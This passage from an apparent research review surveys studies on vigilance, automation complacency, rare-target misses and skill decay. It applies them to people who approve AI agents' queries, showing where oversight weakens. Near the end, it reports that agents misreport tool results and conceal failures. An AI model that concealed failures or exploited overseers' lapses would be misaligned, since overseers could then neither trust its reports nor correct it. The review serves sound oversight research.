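The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, people in the varying-reliability group were catching more than 80% of the faults the automation missed, while detection stayed low in the constant-reliability group. Both groups had done well, and about equally so, when they watched the gauges without automation.

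Whether the computer with constant reliability missed two faults per block or seven made no significant difference. This suggests that people became complacent because the computer was predictable rather than because its failures were rare, but 24 people divided among four arrangements are too few to rule out a moderate effect of rarity. Even the better computer failed 12 times an hour, so the experiment did not test anything close to an agent that goes wrong once a month.

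For the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped correcting any faults. People used to constant reliability then improved, but they never caught up with the others. The habit of not looking, which the automation had produced, persisted for at least those 20 minutes. However, nobody had told them that the automation was off, as a query would have.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in all. After about 20 minutes under automation, people were again much worse at detecting failures when its reliability was constant. When the gauges were their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant. They could easily see a faulty gauge, so they missed failures because they had moved their attention elsewhere. The instructions in the 1992 experiment had encouraged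 this by telling people to focus on the joystick and the fuel. "Complacency" is a slightly unfair word for it, because a manager makes the same choice when she leaves an agent to copy files so that she can do her own work, which is why she has the agent.

### Out of the loop

A supervisor who notices a failure may still not know what to do about it, because it is hard to judge or take over a process that automation has been running without you. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems*, give the example of a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated for the loss, so the pilot didn't know about it until the autopilot no longer could. The aircraft fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before the crew recovered it.

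In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people who navigated with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. After the program failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide. How much control they had kept before the failure made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause is that people had shifted from working on the problem to passively following a solution.

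The drawback they describe is slower decisions, which are a serious problem in a cockpit. The delay matters much less for the manager, as long as she realises she needs to read the log, because her agent will wait while she reads it.

Kaber and Endsley then ran an experiment with no failures to detect. Thirty students tried to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, under ten arrangements that ranged from fully manual to fully automatic. In some trials the system gave them manual control at three random moments, for one minute each time. Students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. They eliminated fewer when the computer also helped to generate strategies, perhaps because they then had to consider its suggestions as well as their own. An overseer who has to evaluate an agent's plan likewise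 has to consider strategies that a computer helped to generate.

Another study by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, also with 24 people, found that people performed about as well after a period of automation as before it. A computer took over one of the three flight tasks for ten minutes and then gave it back. However, each group had only six members, they kept doing the other two tasks throughout, and the automated period was short. The researchers left open what would happen after longer periods. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the wider evidence on how the degree of automation affects people as "somewhat mixed".

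*From Here to Autonomy* (2017) nevertheless argues that there is a general "automation conundrum": the more reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about the situation and the less able they are to take over. This agrees with the formal models of skill and effort, but the 1992 comparison of two failures with seven does not support it. The conundrum and the 1992 result may both be right, since a person can be equally inattentive at two levels of reliability and still understand less at the higher one, where she has had less to do.

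### A query is an alarm

An obvious objection to applying any of this to an AI system that asks for help is that the system's query is itself an alarm. Mackworth's subjects had to notice a double step, and the supervisors had to notice a gauge while a green light indicated that all was well, whereas the manager only has to pick up her phone when the query arrives.

The objection holds for the long watch. The fall in performance in the first half hour, the effect of the event rate and the low detection rates under constant reliability all come from people who had to spot something unprompted, so they should not be used to predict how often an overseer will wrongly approve a query. Mackworth's telephone call even suggests that the interruption helps the overseer, and *The vigilance decrement* describes a quick rise in alertness after a warning signal as a normal response, distinct from the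 slow changes over a long watch.

The objection is weaker for the criterion, because in some vigilance experiments people had to answer every item and so could not overlook that an answer was due. In Parasuraman's 1979 experiment, listeners heard a sound every two or four seconds and rated each one, on a four-point scale, for whether it contained a signal. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms both declined in all four versions of the task, which is what a stricter criterion would produce. Sensitivity fell only in the version that combined the faster rate with a comparison from memory.

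Those listeners were in effect answering a stream of queries, yet they still drifted towards answering "no signal", which for an overseer means approval. The closest parallel is a reviewer with a long queue, although she works far more slowly than one item every four seconds. An overseer who gets one query a fortnight has no session during which her criterion could drift, but she may still have learned over the months to expect harmless queries.

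Drivers of partly automated cars are a closer match for the rest of the problem. The car drives itself until it reaches its limits, then alerts the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long this takes. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration and not just a visual signal, when they had not been holding a device or looking at another task, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

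An alarm helps, and its form matters, but a driver's response also depends on what she was doing beforehand and how recently she has practised. A person who gets one query a fortnight may respond to each one rather like a driver taking over for the first time. A delay of seconds matters only if the agent will go ahead unless the person cancels in time.

In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang stress that some drivers took much longer than average to respond, and that collisions come from these outliers. Studies with longer average times also had more variation between drivers, so a design that slows the average response probably also produces more very slow ones.

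Martens and Zhang add that their meta-analysis measured how long a takeover took, not how good it was. A driver can have her hands on the wheel before she knows what is in the next lane. In a simulator study that gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning before an obstacle, they could take over within a couple of seconds in either case. With only five seconds, they braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots. Drivers used the extra two seconds to decide what to do. Takeover times can even be misleading, because urgency shortens them without giving drivers a better view of the road. Similarly, a manager's reply to her agent within ten seconds shows that the alarm works, but it is little evidence that she judged the situation well.

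She also already has an opinion of the agent when it asks. In the gauge experiments, people whose automation had behaved consistently stopped checking it. A query interrupts that habit by requiring an answer, but she can answer without checking. If the last 25 requests were all in order, approving them unread would have worked every time. The gauge experiments didn't measure how often people do this. They tested whether people checked without being prompted, and the computer never asked anyone to approve a correction.

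The objection fails completely when the AI system should ask and doesn't. Kaber and Endsley also describe the 1987 Northwest Airlines crash at Detroit, which killed all but one person on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats for take-off. They relied on an automatic system to warn them of such a mistake and did not check for themselves, and the system failed. An overseer who relies on queries to alert her to problems can likewise take an agent's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

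Tan and colleagues use the term "silent reliability degradation" for a related problem, in which a system gets worse without any sign of change and its operators have to infer this from scattered errors while doing their own work. To catch a bad action that the agent never asked about, the manager would have to watch the agent for a rare fault, unprompted, while doing other tasks. The older experiments apply almost directly to this situation, and in them people detected failures worst when the automation's reliability had stayed constant. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored better when the system adjusted which tasks it left to them, but an agent that acts alone for weeks makes no such adjustments.

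## Experiments on finding rare targets

Vigilance experiments suggest that people find rare things less often, but the signals in those experiments appeared only briefly, so a watcher could miss one for that reason alone. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a mammogram, by contrast, stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An AI system's query likewise waits for the overseer's answer.

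Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, let volunteers search crowded pictures, somewhat like X-rays of luggage, for as long as they liked, and told them after each answer whether it was right. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

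Psychologists call this rise in the share of targets missed the low-prevalence effect. The number missed can still fall. At those rates, a searcher who views 1,000 pictures misses 35 of 500 targets at 50% prevalence and 3 of 10 at 1%. An organisation that only counts the bad actions its overseers let through could therefore see the count fall while the overseers get worse at stopping them.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 40% to 60% of displays and one with targets in 1% to 30%. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), meaning they needed much more evidence to report a target. Their sensitivity was lower by 0.13, too little to distinguish from no change. The criterion shifted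 more when the gap in prevalence was larger, and the shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

The figure of 1.80 may be somewhat too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which could be because small studies that found little shift went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks are a likelier reason. They had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the publications gave too little data.

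People also differ widely in how often they miss rare targets, so an average miss rate of 30% is a poor guide to how any one overseer will do. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes an experiment in which 3 of 40 people found none of the rare targets and 8 found all of them.

### Radiologists, screeners and players of a phone game

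Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the workload of a hospital's breast-screening service under invented names. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, and none of them reported recognising a test case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, at 50% prevalence.

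The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. The 15 cancers missed in routine work showed visible signs of disease, since all six readers in the session found the same seven and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two conditions differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that people can be expected to try harder for real patients, which would have reduced the misses in the clinic. But a false alarm in the clinic sends a healthy woman for more tests, whereas in the session it had no consequences for patients. That alone could have made the radiologists readier to report cancer in the session, so rarity may account for less than the full 18 percentage points.

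The false-alarm rates were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session. With these figures, the formulas give a criterion (c) of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session, so the radiologists wanted more evidence when cancer was rare. The formulas also give a lower d′ in the clinic, 1.37 against 1.79, which would suggest that the radiologists were less able to recognise cancer there. But with only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Treating 14 readers with different criteria as one person also lowers d′.

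Earlier evidence from radiology had seemed to contradict the low-prevalence effect. In a 2003 laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not affect how well radiologists separated diseased from healthy images. But when they reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. A change of criterion alone would produce both results.

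Airport screeners show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists them with radiologists and drivers among the groups that experiments have found susceptible. In the study of screeners, published in 2013, Wolfe and others tested people who had just finished their training. In a separate experiment, which Wolfe describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, untrained volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags held one and about 40% when 2% did.

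Much rarer targets are hard to study in a laboratory, because participants would have to view thousands of pictures to encounter a handful. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by analysing millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The relationship was logarithmic, so each tenfold fall in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

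The game varied how often each kind of item appeared, not only how often a bag contained anything illegal. Cancer screening is similar. Mitroff and Biggs put the rate of cancer in mammograms at about 0.5%, but one sign of it, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. Likewise, a reviewer who refuses an agent's request every other day may be well prepared for the usual reasons to refuse and still approve a request that poses a kind of danger she has met only once. The game can't show whether players missed the rarest items because they didn't expect them or because they had too little practice at recognising them.

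### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the 2005 design with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds in blurred grey photographs. Tools appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays, and the computer announced before each set whether they would be common or rare. Ten participants had only two keys, for "present" and "absent". They missed 10% of the tools at the 50% frequency, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%, although Fleck and Mitroff had warned them against answering "absent" automatically.

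False alarms became rarer as well, falling from 0.70% of the tool-free displays at the highest prevalence to 0.06% at the lowest. The formulas then give:

50% prevalence: d′ = 1.28 − (−2.46) ≈ 3.7, and c ≈ 0.59

2% prevalence: d′ = 0.50 − (−3.24) ≈ 3.7, and c ≈ 1.37

Participants could tell a tool from a toy equally well in both conditions, but they demanded more evidence when tools were rare. The d′ values are less precise than their close match suggests, because each false-alarm rate is based on only six or seven errors across the whole group.

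A raised criterion affects only judgments about things a person looks at, and people often never look at a rare target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite an eye-tracking experiment in which targets appeared in 10% of displays and searchers never looked at the target in 76% of the misses. The usual explanation is that people learn to stop searching sooner after a run of empty displays. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people had been answering about a quarter of a second faster just before they missed a tool than just before they found one.

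Stopping early doesn't explain how far false alarms fell, though. A person who leaves a quarter of every display unsearched should have about a quarter fewer hits and a quarter fewer false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff's participants had 23% fewer hits and 91% fewer false alarms, so they must also have become more reluctant to report what they saw. Wolfe and his colleagues penalised people for very fast answers, but the miss rate stayed high.

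Becker and colleagues removed the option of ending a search early. They analysed data from 193 people who searched for a T or an L among similar shapes in an online task. For some, the shapes drifted across the screen continuously for 24 minutes, so there were no separate displays to finish. For the others, each still display stayed on screen for six seconds whatever they pressed. People missed more targets when 10% of the six-second periods contained one than when 40% did, and the effect was about as large with moving shapes as with still ones.

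In a second experiment, people looked for both letters in the same session, and one letter was four times as common as the other. They missed the rarer letter more often. If people missed letters only because they stopped searching early, they should miss both equally often, because they wouldn't know which one they had left unseen. Becker and colleagues therefore favour an explanation based on the guidance of attention, in which people inspect only the items that attract their attention strongly enough, and a rare target is less likely to do so. Eye-movement studies cited in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) fit this account. People take longer before they first look at a rare target, and then take longer to recognise it.

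Fleck and Mitroff tested a different explanation by giving their other ten participants a third key that reversed their previous answer. Before corrections, these participants missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools, much like the first group. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

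If that were generally true, an undo button would solve most of the problem. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, and Peltier and Becker failed to replicate the original finding in a 2016 study. Slips of the finger probably matter most when people answer very fast, and Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds on average. A manager who taps "approve" on her phone between two other messages may well make the same kind of slip, and if the agent erases the server at once, she can't correct it.

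The most recent explanation for why people miss rare targets is mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues had 60 people search for a T among Ls, 1,420 times each. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 of them and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare. Once the analysis included mind wandering, target prevalence added little or nothing to predictions of who would miss a target.

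Despite their paper's title, Dewis and colleagues conclude that prevalence probably also has some direct effect. Two of their results support this. Mind wandering made people slower to answer "absent", whereas rarity made them faster, so wandering can't explain the faster answers. The low-prevalence group also reported clearly more wandering only after displays that contained a target. Participants couldn't know in advance which displays those were, so boredom should have produced more wandering during the empty ones too. Perhaps finding a target makes people think they had been concentrating, in which case some of the reported wandering resulted from missing the target rather than causing the miss.

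These causes can all operate at once, but they would not affect every overseer equally. The reviewer with 50 queries a day has far more chances to lose focus or answer from habit than the manager who hears from her agent once a fortnight.

### When rarity makes people object more

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found an effect in the opposite direction. In one experiment, students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, blue ones gradually became rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In other experiments, students did this even when they knew that blue dots would become rarer or could earn money by staying consistent. Similarly, when threatening faces became rarer, students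 began to see neutral faces as threatening.

Another of these experiments closely resembles a permission query. Eighty-four students played the part of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals averaging about 25 words. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people an itch-causing plant described as a natural remedy for itching. The other students, for whom the share stayed at a third, did not show this change.

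If overseers react this way, they will refuse more borderline requests as a company's agent improves. That would waste time but wouldn't let more bad actions through, so it matters a lot which of the two effects applies to an overseer.

Whether people become more or less willing to report a target as it gets rarer depends partly on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed coloured dots to 51 people and cut the share of blue ones from 50% to 10%. People became less willing to say "blue" when they learned after each answer whether it was right, and more willing when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart (d′) barely changed in either case.

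Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback can track only their own answers. If they notice that they rarely say "blue" any more, they may suspect that they have become too strict and start to accept more doubtful dots. People with feedback can see that more and more of their errors are false alarms, so they say "blue" less often. Those who began with feedback stayed reluctant to say "blue" in a later session without it. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who began with feedback did not widen the category at all.

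Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested whether feedback has the same influence on visual search. In one experiment, 106 people looked for a T among Ls and received feedback. They missed more targets when 20% of displays contained one than when 80% did. In the other, 98 people did the same task without feedback. Prevalence had no reliable effect on their misses, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rarer. Most overseers would encounter targets at a rate well below 20%, so the experiment can't rule out that misses rise without feedback at those lower rates.

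Caruso and colleagues also review several tasks closer to professional judgement. The table shows their account of these tasks alongside the results for dots and letters.

| Task | Rare targets, with feedback | Rare targets, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a dot is blue | Less willing to say "blue" | More willing to say "blue" |
| Finding a T among Ls | More misses | No reliable change in misses; more false alarms |
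| Deciding whether two photos show the same stranger | More mismatches missed | No low-prevalence effect |
| Classifying skin lesions | Less willing to report disease | Slightly more willing to report disease |
| Spotting road hazards | More misses | No low-prevalence effect |
| Identifying cancerous blood cells (novices and experts) | Less willing to report cancer | No significant change |

Face matching is a particularly useful comparison because the person has to notice that two things don't match. An overseer does something similar when she compares an agent's plan with the instructions she gave it. Papesh, Heisick and Warner, who ran the face-matching study, think feedback mattered because it taught people how rare mismatches were.

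That interpretation would also explain why some experiments found the low-prevalence effect without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, but they told participants how common the tools would be. Radiologists seldom learn immediately whether a reading was right, but they know from their profession that cancer is rare in screening. Dewis and colleagues and Becker and colleagues also gave no feedback and found more misses at a prevalence of 10%. Feedback is therefore not necessary for the effect in visual search. In the pooled data of Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every answer enlarged the shift in criterion by about 0.97 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval of 0.08 to 1.86.

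Most overseers would get lopsided feedback. When the manager approves a harmless action, nothing bad happens, and when she refuses one, somebody complains about the delay. But if she approves a harmful action, the damage may not be discovered for months, and if she refuses it, she may never find out what it would have done. Nearly everything she learns therefore suggests that she should approve. If she responds as people did in the experiments with feedback, she will become more reluctant to refuse. A reviewer who gets no feedback may instead start to refuse more borderline requests, as Levari's students did.

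### From pictures to an AI's request

An overseer usually has to read a query and reason about it, which takes much longer than finding a T. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their kind of experiment applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray scan and view fewer than 100 images a day. Six years later, the mammogram study found that experienced radiologists missed many more cancers in their ordinary work than in the special session. Slow, expert reading does not seem to be enough to keep people from missing rare targets, though the study tested judgments of images rather than of arguments for taking an action.

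How much of the search research applies depends on what the overseer has to examine. If the manager opens the log of four hours' work to look for a skipped folder, she can stop too soon or pass over the important line, like someone searching a suitcase. If she reads only a two-sentence request, she has almost nothing to search, but she still has to decide how much suspicion justifies a refusal. That threshold, called the criterion, is therefore the part of this research most likely to carry over. Prevalence changed it for disks, faces, blood cells and written proposals, though not always in the same direction.

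The overseer also has a vaguer target than most of these participants had. In *How did I miss that?*, twelve people searched for specific targets and broader categories of target at the same time. When the two kinds were equally common, they missed 9% of the specific targets and 23% of the category targets. When category targets were rarer, they missed 5% of the specific targets and 37.5% of the category targets. The gap closed only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. An overseer's category is something like "any action the owner of these files would object to", which is broader than any category in a visual search experiment and probably easier to overlook.

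Levari's ethics experiment is the only one of these in which people read requests and granted or refused permission, and it found more refusals, not more misses. But the students received no feedback, had nothing to check beyond the 25 words of each proposal, and knew that no real study depended on their answers. They also started with a session in which a third of the proposals were unethical. An overseer whose agent has behaved well from the start has no such session, and so no earlier standard to drift from.

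Most participants judged hundreds of cases within an hour or two, which gave them good evidence of how rare the targets were. At 26 queries a year, the manager would need 38 years to see a thousand. A run of 25 harmless requests is weak evidence that she will hardly ever have to refuse, though it may make her feel sure of it. Even if 11% of the agent's requests were bad, such a run would occur about once in 20 times. The reviewer with 50 queries a day sees a thousand in a month, so the experiments describe the reviewer's situation far better than the manager's.

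## Studies of skills that are seldom used

The reviewer with 50 queries a day may grow reluctant to refuse, but she gets practice at judging requests, while the manager gets almost none. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same problem among operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. Between those times, she mostly watches, so she loses the practice that made her good at the job.

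An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner again. The operator also usually takes over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than an ordinary day.

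Knowledge fades in the same way, because people most easily recall what they use often. People also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire the same skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most investment in training operators.

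### How fast unused skills fade

In 1998 Arthur and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 53 articles that had tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. They measured the change in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation takes an average performer down to a level that only about 16% of people were below when training ended. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reproduces their results:

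| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

Tatel gives the last figure as −1.40 elsewhere. The losses don't grow steadily, probably because researchers used different tasks for different intervals, so the table is not a forgetting curve for any one skill. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year.

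People's performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. It fell by 1.02 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.33 when they scored speed. An overseer does mental work in which accuracy matters most, so both comparisons suggest that her skill is the kind that declines more.

Tatel's own meta-analysis is much larger, with 1,352 results from 457 sources, but it covers only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. Skill loss grew by about 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. The journal article *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) reports the same monthly rates. It also reports that people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

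That is a slower initial decline than in the 1998 analysis. When Tatel applied the 1998 method to only the movement-skill studies from the same period, the average loss of accuracy in the first week was 0.13 instead of 1.01. The 1998 analysis had included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which may explain part of the difference. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results relevant to workplace training, also found a smaller average loss, 0.38, and no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap. So there is good evidence that unused skills fade, but there is no single rate we could apply to an overseer.

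Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had occasional chances to practise, even if the only practice was an earlier test. Tatel also found that people tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones, perhaps because complex tasks take more effort to learn. However, the complex tasks were more often real-world tasks, so complexity itself may not be the reason.

Tatel also thinks that many studies underestimate the loss of skill, because people relearn during the test. Suppose a golfer returns after a year, misses the first putt by two feet and leaves the next nine within six inches of the hole, so that her average looks good. Early studies of typing and juggling found that people regained a lost skill much faster than they had first learned it. The underestimate matters more for an overseer who answers one query every two weeks than for a golfer, because only the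 overseer's first attempt counts.

Studies of working professionals are mostly medical. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (2020) reviewed 40 studies published since 2010, and 39 of them concerned medicine. Most found that competence declined over time, but the review describes research on complex skills as limited. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass the test two years after qualifying in first aid and basic life support.

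### Pilots who had stopped navigating

In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. They could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at the thinking involved, such as remembering procedures and working out where the aircraft was.

Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether this weakens pilots' manual flying skills. The researchers put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

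The pilots steered well when they approached the airport area without an autopilot or a display showing them how to move the controls. They left their assigned course once in 48 assignments, although only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised flying that way. They controlled their speed less reliably, and some of their errors came when part of the automation was still on.

The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment and reach the beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use it. But seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The mistakes came mainly from failing to check the chart, work out where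 the aircraft was and decide what to do next.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made some instruments go wrong. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. Five did not check the other altimeters. All five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the other 11. An overseer who receives a query could be in the same position. The manager, for example, might suspect that the copy had finished too quickly but not know which files to open.

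Pilots whose airline training had at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had already pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommended teaching operators general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

The experiment did not include an earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't show how much worse they had become. All 16 remembered thorough training in beacon navigation and none still practised it, so forgetting is a likely explanation. Inattention may be another. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps following what the computer is doing helps pilots keep their skills, or inattentive pilots just make more mistakes.

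### Doctors who had started to use AI

A study of colonoscopy comes closer to AI oversight. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen. The system was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

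Before AI assistance became routine, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients examined without AI. Afterwards, the rate in patients examined without AI was 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad of University College London called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

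The study does not establish that AI caused the fall, because the researchers compared two periods that differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The difference remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers did not record how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could strongly affect how many adenomas they found.

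The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If the AI helped at all, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become less careful whether or not the AI was on.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. They performed at least 648 examinations without AI in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than before, so they had plenty of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off, which more practice would do little to fix.

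Later evidence has not settled the question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports a prospective trial, one with measurements planned in advance, that counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the research inconsistent and cites a prospective trial, apparently the same one, that found neither deskilling nor improvement.

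### Forgotten, never learned, or out of touch

An overseer who makes a mistake may have forgotten the relevant skill or never learned it. The manager who approves a bad copy, for example, may have moved servers herself years ago or may never have done it. The mistake looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. If she has forgotten how to compare two disks, a short refresher may be enough, since people relearn a skill faster than they first learn it. If she never knew how, she needs full training, with practice and feedback.

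The manager may also have the skill but not know what the agent has been doing. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The manager could do the equivalent by spending time with the log. One way to distinguish this problem from a lack of skill is to give her the full record and as long as she wants. If she still can't find the fault, she probably lacks the skill.

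AI may also prevent people from acquiring skills. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI assistance affected how well people learned a programming library, and the effect depended on how they used the assistant. Because the experiment studied people learning a skill, it doesn't show how fast an expert would lose one.

It isn't clear what skill a person needs to oversee an AI agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a person who approves an agent's actions has to judge each one as an expert in the task would, foresee side effects, and keep track of a plan with many steps. Much of this is ordinary knowledge of the work, such as knowing what a complete set of client files looks like, and it can fade like any other knowledge.

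Overseers also need to know how agents go wrong, which few people have had time to learn. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes invent tools that don't exist, misreport what a tool returned or describe their own work in ways that conceal failures. An overseer who has checked human colleagues for twenty years may not think to look for these problems. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, even experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts also relied on AI too much when the work was slightly outside their field, for example in an unfamiliar programming language.

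This knowledge can also become outdated even if no one forgets it. A radio beacon works much as it did when the pilots trained, but a company may replace its agent several times in a year, and the new one may make different mistakes. The manager could remember every fault she has seen and still be unprepared for the new agent's mistakes. No study of skill decay measures this loss, because researchers test people on the same task they originally learned.

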